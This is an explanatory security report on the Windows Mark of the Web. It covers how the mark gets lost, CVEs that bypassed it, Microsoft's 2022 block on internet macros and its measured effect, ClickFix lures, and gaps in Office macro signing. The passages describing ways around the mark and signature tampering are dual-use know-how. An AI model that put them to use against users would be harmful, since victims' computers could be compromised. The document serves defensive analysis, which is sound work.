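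Some programs refuse marked files. In 2024 attackers were sending people files for the Microsoft Management Console, an administration tool. Windows displayed its standard warning, and if the user accepted it, the attacker could run any code. Microsoft then changed the console to reject console files from the internet, since nearly all legitimate ones are already on the computer. Lawrence's 2024 post about protecting applications, *Mark-of-the-Web* (text/plain), describes the change. The console also rejects a file if Windows cannot determine its zone. But a malicious file that has lost its mark still passes, because Windows reports it as local.

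Programmers have made mistakes in checking the mark. Lawrence's earlier post for them, text/plain's *Mark-of-the-Web*, advises against reading the stream directly and recommends calling a Windows function that also considers where the file is. The mark may lower the trust that a file's location gives it, but not raise it. Windows should therefore treat a file on a trusted company server as an internet file if it has an internet mark, but must not treat a file on a remote server as local even if it has a mark for zone 0.

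The program that opens internet shortcuts did not follow this advice. It checked only for the stream, so it did not treat a shortcut on an attacker's server as suspicious, and it suppressed an important warning. Microsoft fixed this flaw in February 2024.

### One attachment from the inbox to the disk

Suppose an accounts clerk receives a supplier's invoice by email, as a Word document containing a macro.

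1. The clerk saves the attachment from Outlook with "Save As". Outlook writes the document to the disk and marks it with zone 3.
2. The clerk moves the document to another NTFS disk, and Windows copies the mark with it.
3. The clerk double-clicks the document, and the Shell passes it to Word.
4. Word finds that the document came from the internet and opens it in Protected View. The clerk can read the invoice, but the macro does not run.
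5. If the clerk leaves Protected View, Word still blocks the macro unless another rule permits it, such as one for trusted publishers.

Word can take the precautions in steps 4 and 5 only if Outlook wrote the mark in step 1. When Lawrence tested Outlook 2010, it marked attachments that users opened with a double-click or saved with "Save As", but not those they dragged into a folder. If a clerk had dragged the stranger's invoice onto the desktop, Word would have treated it as a local file. Lawrence expected to find this gap in many programs, because a program cannot easily determine where a dragged file will land. His test is old and may not describe current versions of Outlook.

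### Where the mark gets lost

Outlook's gap is one case in which a program doesn't write the mark. For a few years, Firefox omitted it when the user chose to open a download instead of saving it. The curl command-line download tool included with Windows 11 doesn't write it either, and a script can fetch files without marking them. Even a program that does write the mark may do so shortly after saving the file. If an attacker can get another application to open the file in that interval, the application will find no mark.

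A file also loses its mark when it is copied to a disk that cannot store the mark. USB sticks often use the older FAT32 file system, which does not support additional streams, and CDs do not support them either. If the clerk copies the invoice to such a stick and from there to a colleague's computer, the colleague gets an unmarked file.

Whether a file from a cloud folder has the mark depends on how it reached the computer. A browser marks a document downloaded from OneDrive if OneDrive's address is in the internet zone. According to Microsoft, the same document has no mark if the OneDrive sync program downloads it, or if the user selects "Open in Desktop App" on the website. The supplier's invoice could therefore lose its mark when the clerk puts it in a shared folder and the sync program copies it to everyone else's computer. Microsoft suggests "Open in Desktop App" for finance departments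 that need to run macros from OneDrive. This is reasonable if only trusted colleagues can add files to the folder, and Microsoft warns companies to control who can.

Users can also remove the mark on purpose, either by ticking "Unblock" in the file's properties or by using a PowerShell command. Microsoft recommends this for individual files that the user trusts. Once the mark is gone, Word cannot distinguish a file that the user examined carefully from one they unblocked because a message told them to.

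Windows also sometimes deletes the mark. Lawrence, who called the mark "valuable, but fragile", noted in February 2023 that Windows 11 removes the stream from a downloaded program after a user starts it and SmartScreen checks it.

### Archives and disk images

When someone downloads a ZIP file, the browser marks the ZIP but not the documents inside. The program that extracts the documents has to copy the mark to each of them. Attackers have long used archives to get rid of the mark, and did so more after the 2022 change to Office.

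Lawrence compared five archive tools for his 2016 post. The blog No Longer Set (June 2022) listed tools that kept the mark, based on a comparison by Nobutaka Mantani.

| Tool | Lawrence's result, with version | June 2022 list |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Explorer | Kept the mark | Keeps the mark |
| WinRAR | Kept the mark (5.31) | Keeps the mark |
| WinZip | Kept the mark (20.0) | Keeps the mark |
| 7-Zip | Lost the mark on extraction (15.14) | Not listed |
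| IZArc | Lost the mark (4.2) | Not listed |

The 2022 list also included two other tools, Bandizip and Explzh. IZArc's developer had told Lawrence that the next version would fix the problem.

For years users asked 7-Zip's developer, Igor Pavlov, to add support for the mark. He declined because the overhead of writing an additional stream for every file was "not good in some cases" (Constantinescu, 2022, *7-Zip Now Supports Windows 'Mark-of-the-Web' Security Feature*). In June 2022 he added support in version 22.00 but left it off by default. Users could pass the mark to all extracted files or only to Office files, which 7-Zip recognised by their file extensions (Stevens, 2022, *7-Zip & MoW*). In March 2025 Stevens still gave 7-Zip as an example of a tool that users had to configure to pass on the mark.

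Since version 7.10, WinRAR has passed on only part of the mark's data. *WinRAR MoTW Propagation Privacy* (Stevens, 2025) discusses the change as a privacy measure.

A more recent flaw in 7-Zip involves archives that contain their own mark. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-58052 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, a specially made archive could replace the internet mark on an extracted file with one for zone 0. The archive's sender could therefore falsify the record of where the file came from. 7-Zip's check against this recognised only one way of writing the stream's name. NVD lists versions up to 26.02 as affected, while Debian's *CVE-2026-58052* gives 26.01 as the last affected version.

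Disk images were a harder problem because an ISO file, originally a copy of a CD or DVD, contains its own file system, which is not NTFS and so can't store a mark. Windows opens the image as a new drive when the user double-clicks it, and for years the files on that drive had no mark even if the image did. Lawrence reports in his guidance for programmers that up-to-date versions of Windows 11 now apply the image's mark to the files inside when a program checks their zone, so the files themselves don't need a stream.

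### Flaws that attackers exploited

On 8 November 2022 Microsoft fixed CVE-2022-41091, a flaw that let attackers make files that avoided the mark. Microsoft's *CVE-2022-41091 Windows Mark of the Web Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* confirms that attackers were already using it and names Protected View among the features it weakened. The entry covers Windows 10, Windows 11 and the server versions from 2016 to 2022. According to Red Canary, the update was meant to extend the mark to files inside containers such as disk images.

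Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 5.4 out of 10, partly because an attacker still had to persuade somebody to open a file. But CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws the same day and set a deadline of 9 December for installing the update. CIRCL's *CVE-2022-41091 (GCVE-0-2022-41091)* (2022) reproduces the entry, which records that ransomware campaigns used the flaw. The score measured the small amount of damage the flaw could do by itself, but a criminal could combine it with a malicious document.

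In the second case, 7-Zip did not correctly pass the mark on to files in an archive inside another archive, according to Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-0411*. Trend Micro discovered attacks on Ukrainian organisations on 25 September 2024 and informed Pavlov on 1 October. He fixed the flaw in version 24.09, released on 30 November. Going by Stevens's description of the settings, users who had never turned on 7-Zip's support for the mark would have lost it even when extracting files from a single, un-nested archive.

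The attackers sent some of the Ukrainian emails from real accounts they had taken over at government bodies and companies. One message to a car manufacturer came from an account at the State Executive Service, part of the Ministry of Justice. The inner archive was named to look like a Word document. Because the sender looked plausible and the file had no Mark of the Web, the usual evidence of who wrote a file and how it arrived was misleading.

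*A Shortcut to Coercion* (Dahan, 2026), an analysis for the internet company Akamai, describes the third case, in which a shortcut file made Windows load code from an attacker's server. Windows could have checked the code's signature and origin, but the component that loaded the code never triggered the check. Ukraine's computer emergency team attributed the attacks, which began in December 2025 and also targeted several EU countries, to the hacking group APT28. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-21510, in February 2026.

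The update made Windows check the code before running it, but Windows still contacted the attacker's server before the check. As soon as a user opened the folder containing the shortcut, Windows tried to fetch an icon from the server and sent it a scrambled form of the user's password. Dahan reported this separate flaw to Microsoft, and it is now listed as CVE-2026-32202. By the end of April attackers were using this flaw too, according to Help Net Security's *CISA, Microsoft warn of active exploitation of Windows Shell vulnerability (CVE-2026-32202)* (2026).

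MITRE's *Windows Mark of the Web Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) records another way around the mark, CVE-2026-45595, which Microsoft disclosed on 9 June 2026.

### A missing mark and a missing signature

Most of these failures make a file look local, because files are unmarked by default. A letter the clerk typed this morning has no mark, and neither does a malicious invoice copied from a USB stick. Windows could have written a zone 0 mark on local files, but it never does. A program that finds no mark therefore cannot distinguish a local file from one that lost its mark along the way, and it normally treats the file as local.

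Unlike a lost mark, a damaged signature causes Office to treat a macro as untrusted. If a virus or a faulty tool damaged the signature, Word 2000 would not run the macro under its High setting. The company might lose an afternoon's work, but someone would notice and could sign the macro again. When a file loses its mark, everything appears to work normally, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

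An attacker can make an internet file look local if just one program or disk between the internet and the victim drops the mark, whereas making an unsigned macro look signed by a trusted publisher requires the publisher's key or a way to get the publisher to sign it. Microsoft can fix its own programs, but it does not control 7-Zip or the file system on a USB stick.

Signatures keep this advantage only if the software refuses whatever arrives without one, which Office no longer did by default after 2007.

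The payment agent from the earlier example could have either weakness. Suppose its software labels supplier documents as external and treats all unlabelled text as the company's own. An invoice that lost its label during conversion to plain text would count as internal, just as Windows treats an unmarked file as local. If the software instead accepted a procedure only with the finance department's valid signature, a damaged signature would stop the payment run, and somebody would look for the cause. This comparison is an inference from how Windows treats files.

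Treating every unmarked file as dangerous would also have caused problems. Microsoft took a similar approach in 2004, when it restricted all local web pages that lacked the Mark of the Web comment. Readers of the Internet Explorer team's 2005 post complained that their own harmless pages had stopped working properly. One was so tired of clicking the notification bar that he had turned off the restriction for every file on his computer.

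## The 2022 block on internet macros: its rules, its reversal and its measured effect

In 2022 Microsoft removed the button that let Office users enable macros in files from the internet. Security companies saw very few macro attacks in the following year. But criminals had begun to change their methods before the change reached most users, and they have since found other ways to get people to run malicious code.

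### The optional policy of 2016

Microsoft first offered the block as a setting for companies. Its March 2016 post *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection* introduced a policy that administrators could turn on separately for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The policy blocked macros in documents from websites or storage services such as Dropbox, and in attachments from senders outside the company. It exempted documents that employees opened from their own OneDrive or their company's online storage.

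After the employee in Microsoft's example leaves Protected View, Word displays a message that his administrator has blocked the macros. He cannot enable them from within the document, so he becomes suspicious and reports the file to the IT department. Real employees may be less alert, but the macro would stay off even if they suspected nothing. Microsoft also hoped that a stricter message would help people tell a risky file from their normal work, which the old warning had not done.

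Customers mostly responded by asking for the same feature in the previous version, Office 2013. Microsoft added it that September, according to its *Office 2013 can now block macros to help prevent infection* (2016). It made the block the default for subscribers with Windows 10 S, a locked-down edition of Windows, according to its *Block suspicious macros in Office on Windows 10 S*.

Other users kept the "Enable Content" button unless an administrator turned the policy on. Some small companies may not have had that option. Microsoft currently supports macro policies in the enterprise edition of its Office subscription but not the business edition, so companies with the business edition depend on the default.

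### The timeline

On 7 February 2022 Microsoft announced that it would block internet macros by default in Access, Excel, PowerPoint, Visio and Word. The change applied only to Windows. It reached users at different times because Microsoft distributes Office through several update channels, and many large companies choose one that delivers new features months after some other customers get them.

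| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2022 | Microsoft announces the block |
| 12 April 2022 | Rollout begins in the preview of the Current Channel |
| 6 June 2022 | The Current Channel, the default for updates, first gets the block |
| Early July 2022 | Microsoft withdraws the block from the Current Channel |
| 20 July 2022 | Microsoft announces that it is resuming the rollout |
| 27 July 2022 | Rollout begins again in the Current Channel |
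| 11 October 2022 | The Monthly Enterprise Channel gets the block |
| 10 January 2023 | The Semi-Annual Enterprise Channel gets the block |
| 14 February 2023 | Microsoft extends the block to Publisher |
| 13 August 2024 | Microsoft extends the block to Project |

The Stack's *Microsoft backtracks on change to block Office macros, despite security concerns* gives the June date and the original schedule. Microsoft had planned to bring the block to the Monthly Enterprise Channel in July 2022 and to the last companies in January 2023. The reversal therefore delayed the block in the monthly channel by about three months but did not change the final date.

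### Why Microsoft reversed the change

Microsoft withdrew the block without an announcement. In early July, a customer, Vince Hardwick, was trying to reproduce the new warning, found that it no longer appeared, and asked about it on a Microsoft forum. According to The Hacker News (2022), Microsoft employee Angela Robertson replied on 6 July that a rollback had started "based on feedback received" and apologised that it had begun before Microsoft could announce it. Two days later the company said that the rollback was temporary and that it would make changes "to enhance usability".

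Microsoft did not explain what the feedback was. The security company Duo called the details scant. On 22 July, after Microsoft had resumed the rollout, ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022) still found "surprisingly little information" about the reasons.

One commenter quoted by The Stack welcomed the rollback because small and medium-sized businesses, unlike large enterprises, had no teams to deal with the Mark of the Web. When Microsoft resumed the rollout, it announced clearer documentation for users and administrators, with files on SharePoint and network shares as examples, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Resumes Rollout of Macro Blocking Feature*. Office can block macros in a company's own files if, for instance, employees reach the server by its IP address, because Windows may then not recognise the server as internal. Some companies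 had probably lost the use of macros they needed in internal files, and Microsoft probably judged that better instructions would be enough.

Hardwick had the opposite complaint. His company had been "scrambling" since mid-June to get a certificate and sign its macros, and Microsoft withdrew the block just after the company had paid for the certificate and got everything working again. This is only one case, but it suggests that the one-click button had been a reason for companies not to sign their macros.

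Security specialists criticised the rollback. Sherrod DeGrippo, who led threat research at the email security company Proofpoint, told Duo that she expected criminals to return to macro documents. The rollback in the Current Channel lasted about three weeks, too short to test her prediction.

### How Office decides about a marked file

When a user opens a file that contains macros and has an internet mark, Office makes a series of checks and stops at the first one that settles the matter. Microsoft documents this order for the subscription version:

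1. If the file is in a Trusted Location, Office enables the macros.
2. If the macros have a digital signature and the signer's certificate is among the device's trusted publishers, Office enables them.
3. If an administrator has set a policy that allows or blocks the macros, Office follows the policy.
4. If the user opened the file before the 2022 change and clicked "Enable Content", Office enables the macros.
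5. Otherwise, Office blocks the macros and displays a new warning.

Only the last step was new. Before the change, a file that got that far normally opened with the notification bar and its button.

Suppose the accounts clerk from the earlier example opens the supplier's invoice, an unsigned Word document that arrived by email. It is not in a Trusted Location, the clerk has never opened it before, and the company has set no policy, so Word reaches the last step and blocks the macro. A year earlier, the clerk could have left Protected View and run the macro with a click.

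The clerk next opens a workbook emailed by a software vendor. The vendor signed its macros, and the company's IT department has added the vendor's certificate to the list of trusted publishers. The workbook has the same internet mark as the invoice, but the trusted signature overrides it, because Excel checks the signature at the second step and enables the macros before reaching the block. The signature check also comes before the policy check, so in the documented order the vendor's macros would run even if the company had turned on the 2016 policy.

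Microsoft intended this, and advises companies to ask their software vendors to sign macros so that the macros keep working after the change. But it warns that Office will run every macro validly signed with a trusted publisher's certificate. If a stranger forwards an old signed workbook from a trusted vendor, Excel should treat it as if the vendor had just sent it.

If the publisher who signed a file is not on the list, Office treats the file as unsigned and blocks its macros unless a policy or an earlier approval allows them. Office 2003, on its High setting, would have asked the user whether to trust the signer. For files from the internet, the 2022 rule is stricter on this point than the old signed-only default.

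Finally, the clerk opens an unsigned budget workbook that a colleague at another company sent in 2021. The clerk clicked "Enable Content" at the time, and Excel still treats the workbook as a trusted document, so the macros run at the fourth step. Honoring earlier approvals kept files in daily use from breaking, but it also preserved approvals that users had given by following instructions in a malicious document.

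An administrator can overrule those approvals with a policy, but only in the subscription version of Office. Versions that customers buy once, such as Office 2019, check for an earlier approval before they check the policies, so an employee's earlier approval takes priority over the administrator's policy.

The payment agent from the earlier example would have a similar weakness if its software ran its checks in the same order as Office. If an outsider emailed it last year's signed procedure, the software would accept the signature and ignore that the document came from outside. This is an inference from Office's rules.

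### The exception for Excel add-ins

Excel add-ins, which are files that give Excel extra functions, can also contain macros. If an add-in has an internet mark, Excel loads it in a disabled state, even if a trusted publisher signed it. To enable it, the user has to remove the mark or save the add-in in a Trusted Location.

Microsoft introduced this rule in 2016, six years before the block, as part of security work related to its bulletin MS16-088. It did not apply the rule to PowerPoint add-ins, for which a trusted signature is still enough.

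The vendor in the example can therefore email a signed workbook whose macros run at once, but not a signed Excel add-in. The customer has to unblock the add-in by hand, which deletes the record that it came from the internet. Microsoft's guide does not explain why Excel add-ins need stricter treatment than workbooks. The exception shows that Microsoft could have made the mark override the signature for other files too, but chose not to.

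### What replaced the one-click button

The old bar was headed "Security Warning" and had an "Enable Content" button. The new one is headed "Security Risk" and reads "Microsoft has blocked macros from running because the source of this file is untrusted." Its only button, "Learn More", opens an article on the dangers of macros and how to enable them.

To unblock the macros in a file, the user has to find the file in Windows, right-click it, choose "Properties", tick "Unblock" on the General tab and open the file again. Ticking "Unblock" removes the Mark of the Web. Users could already do this before 2022, but few needed to when a button in the document enabled the macros.

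A criminal could write a lure that explains how to unblock the file, just as earlier lures explained how to enable macros. But the reader would have to follow more steps, most of them outside the document, where the criminal cannot draw an arrow to the right button. People who would click once without thinking probably give up more often when they have to change a file's properties, though neither Microsoft nor Proofpoint has published a measurement of this.

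Office still shows the button by default for files without a mark. Administrators can also restore it for marked files by setting the blocking policy to "Disabled", which Microsoft accepts as a temporary measure while a company tests the change. Microsoft told a customer that even a marked file is not blocked if its mark is for the trusted-sites zone. Anyone who could get a malicious document onto a computer without its internet mark could therefore use the old lures again.

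For employees who need macros, Microsoft recommends a stricter policy that disables every macro not signed by a trusted publisher, in local files as well as those from the internet. The policy resembles the High level of Office 2003, except that High let users choose to trust an unfamiliar signer. Microsoft still considers signed-only macros safest for these employees, but leaves companies to turn the policy on.

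### Proofpoint's measurements

Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*, published after the July 2022 reversal, has the most detailed figures on how criminals reacted. It compares October 2021 with June 2022 by counting email campaigns, which are sets of malicious messages that Proofpoint's researchers had analysed by hand. The counts for VBA alone come from Computer Weekly's report on the same research.

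| Type of campaign | Change from October 2021 to June 2022 |
|---|---|
| Macro-enabled attachments (VBA and Excel 4.0) | Down about 66% |
| VBA macros only | From just under 70 campaigns to just over 21 |
| Container files and Windows shortcuts | Up nearly 175% |
| ISO disk images | Up more than 150% |
| Windows shortcuts | Up 1,675% |

Container files are archives and disk images. A Windows shortcut normally opens a program or document, but an attacker can make one that runs a malicious command.

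The number of campaigns using shortcuts grew by 1,675%, or almost eighteenfold. The percentage is so large because criminals had hardly used shortcuts before. If Proofpoint did not round it, the smallest counts that fit are 4 campaigns before and 71 after. The fall in VBA campaigns, roughly 70%, is easier to interpret because it starts from a larger number.

A count of campaigns, which can differ greatly in size, does not show how many people received the emails or infected their computers. A single group can also affect the count. The number of campaigns with Excel 4.0 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind Emotet was unusually active, and Emotet's activity dropped again in April.

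Macro use may also have fallen by less than Proofpoint's figure of 66%. That figure covers macro-enabled documents attached directly to emails, but criminals could put the same documents inside ZIP or ISO files, and Proofpoint may have counted those campaigns only as containers.

### Whether the block caused the decline

Proofpoint presented the change as a response to Microsoft's announcements. The block itself cannot have caused most of the change, because the measurements end in June 2022. Customers who had chosen a preview version got the block earlier, but other users of the Current Channel did not get it until 6 June, and companies on the slower channels waited until October or January. For most of the nine months, a criminal who sent a macro document could still expect many recipients to see the "Enable Content" button.

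However, criminals may have prepared in advance, since a group that expects to lose its main method has good reason to try another while the old one still brings in money. At least ten of the groups that Proofpoint followed started using shortcuts after February 2022, when Microsoft announced the VBA block. Of the 15 groups that used ISO files during the period, more than half started using them after January.

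Microsoft's separate restriction on Excel 4.0 macros makes the effect of the February announcement of the VBA block harder to isolate. Microsoft announced the Excel 4.0 restriction in October 2021, the first month of Proofpoint's comparison, and began applying it before the VBA block. Proofpoint's 66% decline covers both kinds of macro. VBA campaigns also declined, but not steadily after the February announcement. They increased slightly in March and April, when several groups were using them, and then dropped in May and June.

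Figures from the software company Netskope, which Duo reported during the rollback, also suggest that part of the decline began early. Office documents made up 35% of the malware Netskope recorded in July 2021, but stayed below 15% from February 2022. Microsoft announced the VBA block only on 7 February, so the announcement can hardly explain such a low share that month. The restriction on Excel 4.0 macros fits the date better. The share could also have fallen partly because criminals were sending more malware of other kinds.

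The evidence from 2023 supports Microsoft's change more strongly. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reports that campaigns with either kind of macro fell by nearly 66% in 2022. This is almost the same figure as before, but it compares whole years rather than two months. Proofpoint's researchers saw hardly any macros in early 2023. According to CyberScoop, their data ran from January 2021 to March 2023.

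IBM found much the same in a different dataset. The volume of malicious email carrying VBA documents fell by 93% in 2023 compared with the year before. IBM saw almost none after late March, by which time the block had reached even Microsoft's slowest update channel.

The continued absence of macro documents in 2023 is the best evidence that the block worked. If these documents had still worked well, at least some criminals would probably have gone back to them, as DeGrippo expected criminals to do during the rollback. The 66% decline from October 2021 to June 2022 is a poor measure of the block's effect because the announcement was probably one of several reasons for it.

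The staggered rollout would allow a better test of the block's effect. Between late July and October 2022, computers on the Current Channel had the block and those on the Monthly Enterprise Channel did not. If macro infections fell only in the first group, the block would be the likely cause. Proofpoint and IBM counted the emails that criminals sent, and those counts cannot show whether infections differed between the two groups.

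### Containers, OneNote files and links

Container files were useful to criminals in 2022 because the files inside often did not receive the Mark of the Web. A macro document from an ISO file could therefore still open with the old button for enabling macros. Criminals could also put a shortcut or a program in the container instead of a macro document, as the groups that distributed the Bumblebee malware did.

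Disk images soon became less popular with attackers, and by 2023 ISO files made up only 3% of the archives and containers in the malicious emails that IBM analysed. IBM attributes this to email filters having adapted. Hardly anyone emails a disk image for a legitimate reason, so a filter can treat nearly all of them as suspicious.

In the first three months of 2023, several criminal groups, including the distributors of the Emotet and Qakbot malware, switched to OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, whose notebooks can contain embedded files. In April Microsoft blocked dangerous types of embedded files, and IBM saw very little of the method after March.

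Many groups then put links to their malware in the email itself or in an attached PDF. Companies can't block these as easily as disk images, because ordinary business email is full of links and PDFs.

Other criminals went back to exploiting flaws in old versions of Office. The most common exploit in the malicious emails IBM saw in 2023 used a flaw in the Equation Editor that Microsoft had fixed with an update in November 2017. Criminals had moved from exploits to macros after 2014 partly because macros also worked on updated computers. Once macros were blocked, some evidently decided that enough computers still lacked the 2017 update to make the old exploit worth using.

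In an overview of its 2023 research, Proofpoint concluded that no single technique had replaced macros. One group would try a new method, and others would copy it within weeks or months. The company attributed this experimentation largely to Microsoft's blocks. At least for a time, the blocks made work harder for criminals, who had relied on macros for years and now had to keep testing new methods.

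### Lures that have users paste commands

A more durable replacement, which Proofpoint named ClickFix, appeared in late 2023 and early 2024. Help Net Security's *ClickFix is changing the economics of social engineering* (2026) describes how it works. The victim visits a web page that imitates a browser update, an error message or a check that the visitor is human. A script on the page copies a malicious command to the clipboard. The page displays instructions to open the Windows Run dialog, paste the text and press Enter. The command uses built-in Windows tools, such as PowerShell, to download and run the malware.

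Like the macro lures, ClickFix relies on victims following instructions, but it does not need a document. The victim types or pastes a command into Windows, so Office has no macro to block and no signature or mark to check. Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* reports that many security programs classify the command as legitimate because the user entered it.

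Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025) noted the widespread adoption of ClickFix that year. ClickFix accounted for 47% of the cases in which Microsoft's Defender Experts service identified how attackers first got in, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security company ReliaQuest found ClickFix to be the leading way of delivering malware from March to May 2026.

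The antivirus company ESET (2026) recorded 108% more ClickFix detections in the six months to May 2026 than in the previous six. Part of such an increase can come from better detection. Netskope Threat Labs' *ClickFix*, by contrast, shows a 31% fall from the previous period, though it still ranks the technique first worldwide among the threats Netskope tracks.

Criminals need little skill or money to use it. Help Net Security reports that complete kits cost from $250 a month to $1,800 for a lifetime licence, with updates included. Buyers therefore don't have to maintain the method themselves, as they did when a macro document stopped working and had to be replaced.

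Apple responded by adding a check to macOS that scans commands pasted into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program, and warns the user if they may be malicious. Some attackers then directed their victims to another program, Script Editor, instead. As after the Office block, they switched to another way of running code that still depended on the user's cooperation.

### Whether fewer computers were compromised

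Infections through macros very probably fell after 2022, because criminals almost stopped sending macro documents. The available figures do not show that the total number of compromised computers also fell.

Ransomware attacks were still increasing in the first half of 2026, according to ESET. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) found 38% more reported ransomware incidents in the third quarter of that year than in the second. Where the company could determine how the attackers got in, 19% of ransomware cases began with malware, mostly through ClickFix, and 28% began with a flaw or weakness in a service the victim had exposed to the internet. The latter share was twice that of the previous quarter.

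In February 2022, the former Microsoft security researcher Kevin Beaumont estimated that about a quarter of ransomware attacks began with macros, according to The Stack. His estimate and Beazley Security's 19% are based on different cases, so the difference means little. Together they suggest that tricking employees into running code is still an important way for attackers to get into companies, four years after Microsoft removed the button.

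These figures cannot show what would have happened without the block. Ransomware might have grown faster if criminals could still have used macros, an easy method, alongside ClickFix. A fair estimate of the block's effect would need counts of successful attacks on similar computers from before 2022 until now, which the security companies' reports do not provide. The reports cover different customers and often compare only one quarter or half-year with the previous one.

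Macros have also become less important because email attacks have changed. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that traditional malware made up only 4% to 6% of the malicious attachments and other payloads the company found in email that quarter. Nearly all the others tried to steal passwords. Word documents were still 9% of the total, but many criminals now use them to carry a QR code that leads to a phishing page. In June, 40% of the QR-code attacks that Microsoft detected used a Word document.

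Phishing also grew among serious incidents. Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q2 2026* (2026) reports that attackers got in through phishing in more than half of the cases Talos investigated that quarter, up from about a third the quarter before. An attacker who obtains an employee's password, and gets past any second login check, can read the employer's email and files without running a macro or any other program on the employee's computer.

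## Valid signatures on documents that did what an attacker wanted

Office normally runs a trusted publisher's macros even in a file from the internet, because it checks the signature before it applies the 2022 block. This is safe only if the signature covers everything that affects what the macro does. If it doesn't, an attacker can change the uncovered part without invalidating the signature.

Researchers published three findings of this kind between 2020 and 2023, on macros, Excel add-ins and whole documents. None of the attacks required the signer's private key, unlike attacks with stolen certificates.

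### A macro that Office stores twice

An Office file stores macro code both as the source code the programmer wrote and as a compiled copy, which Office has already translated into a form it can run. If the compiled copy is compatible with the installed version of Office, Office can save time by running it directly instead of translating the source again.

In late 2019, Didier Stevens of the security company NVISO began examining how Office signs macros. NVISO's *Tampering with Digitally Signed VBA Projects* (2020) reports that the signature covers a macro's source code but not the compiled copy.

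In a demonstration, Stevens signed a Word macro that displayed a message box, then replaced its compiled copy with one that opened the Windows calculator. The signature remained valid because it depended on the source code, but Word ran the compiled copy and opened the calculator. An analysis tool that reads source code still showed the message-box macro, so a reviewer who relied on the tool would have approved code that Word did not run.

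Microsoft had documented the gap in its specification for macro files. *2.4.2 Contents Hashes* describes the hash as covering "a subset of the information" in the macro project. Another section, *2.3.4.3 Module Stream*, requires programs to ignore the compiled copy when they read a file. A program that followed this rule would always translate the signed source, so changes to the compiled copy would have no effect. Office did not follow the rule in Stevens's test.

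The second version of the signature format has a field for a hash of the compiled code, but Microsoft's *2.3.2.4.3.2 SpcIndirectDataContentV2* recommends leaving it empty. The compiled code depends on the version of Office and the type of processor, so a signature that covered it might have broken whenever a different version of Office recompiled the macro. That may be why Microsoft left it out.

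NVISO thought the flaw posed little risk to most companies. An attacker would need a macro document with suitable contents that the target company had signed, and would have to know which version of Office the victim used. If a company accepted signatures from anyone with a commercial certificate, an attacker could more easily get such a certificate than exploit the flaw. The flaw therefore mattered most to companies that trusted only their own signatures.

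Microsoft closed NVISO's report because the behaviour was by design. According to NVISO, Microsoft reasoned that users still had to enable the macros in a signed document, and it would reconsider only if someone found a remote attack that did not depend on deceiving the user or intercepting the file. That reasoning is weak when the signer is on the trusted-publisher list, because the signer's macros then run without a prompt. The attacker would still have to persuade somebody to open the document, but people routinely open documents from their own company.

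### CVE-2020-0760 and the V3 signature

Microsoft has acknowledged a flaw in macro signing that sounds like the one NVISO found. It said an attacker might be able to tamper with a signed macro project without invalidating its signature, and it told customers to install the updates for CVE-2020-0760. It also introduced a new signature format, V3, which reached the supported versions of Office between December 2020 and March 2021.

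The two flaws appear to be different. In the notes to an April 2020 update, Microsoft described CVE-2020-0760 as a flaw in which Office "incorrectly loads arbitrary type libraries". A type library is a file that describes another program's functions so that a macro can use them. After the update, Office blocked macros from referencing type libraries, program files and ActiveX controls that were on an internet or intranet server or came from the internet.

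As a result, some companies' macros failed with the message "Can't find project or library". Microsoft told those companies to replace the blocked libraries with local ones. It also let administrators allow libraries from the intranet. None of these changes addressed the compiled copy.

Microsoft's *[MS-OVBA]*, the specification for macro files, suggests that an attacker could point a signed macro to a different type library without changing the older hash. In that hash, one kind of reference to a type library contributes the same single byte for every library. The V3 hash includes the library's full identifier. NVISO had listed references among the things an attacker could not alter without breaking the signature, but the specification contradicts this for the older hash.

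V3 also covers more of the project's settings and the names of its modules. But it still covers the macro's source code and not the compiled copy, so the V3 signature as specified does not close the gap NVISO found. The specification doesn't show whether current versions of Office would still run an altered compiled copy, because Microsoft could have changed that behaviour separately.

Outsiders could not check any of this when V3 was new. roger-eggenberger (2021), in *[MS-OVBA] V3 Signature Documentation?*, asked on a Microsoft forum that May where the format was documented. A Microsoft engineer replied that the new hash would include more content but the company had not yet published the details.

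Office accepts macros with older signatures as validly signed, including the parts that those signatures do not protect, until an administrator turns on a policy that makes Office ignore the older signatures. Microsoft recommended that companies sign their macros again with V3, check that nothing had broken, and then turn on the policy.

Re-signing the macros could take considerable work. Microsoft provided a command-line tool that processed many files at once, but it did not support Access databases. Re-signing also required the private key, so a company that used a vendor's signed macros had to wait for the vendor to re-sign them.

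### Microsoft's signed add-ins

In the second finding, the attacker leaves the signed code unchanged. Outflank, a security company that simulates attacks on its clients, examined the Analysis ToolPak in *A phishing document signed by Microsoft* (2021). The ToolPak is an Excel add-in that Microsoft signs and includes with Office.

The add-in's macro loads the functions that users need from a second file, an XLL, which is an Excel add-in made of compiled code. The macro reads the XLL's name and one of the places to look for it from cells in a hidden worksheet. The signature covers the macro but not the cells, so an attacker could edit them and make Microsoft's signed macro load a malicious file. Excel didn't check the XLL's signature or display a warning, even if the file came from a remote server.

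The unsigned cells determined what Microsoft's macro loaded. The attacker did not have to edit them, because the macro also looked for the XLL in its own folder. A malicious XLL with the expected name was enough if the victim received it together with the document, for example in a ZIP archive.

Outflank also copied the signed macro into other types of Excel file without invalidating the signature. Moving it into an ordinary workbook avoided Excel's stricter rule for add-ins with the Mark of the Web.

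If Microsoft was not on a victim's trusted-publisher list, the victim would see a macro warning with a genuine Microsoft signature, which would probably reassure many people. Outflank found Microsoft's certificate on the list on some clients' computers. On those computers, the macro would run without any warning if the attacker used a copy signed with the matching certificate.

Outflank confirmed the problem in Excel 2013, 2016 and 2019, and found vulnerable signed copies dating back to 2009. Microsoft had timestamped the signatures, and Outflank knew of no way to revoke a timestamped signature on an Office document.

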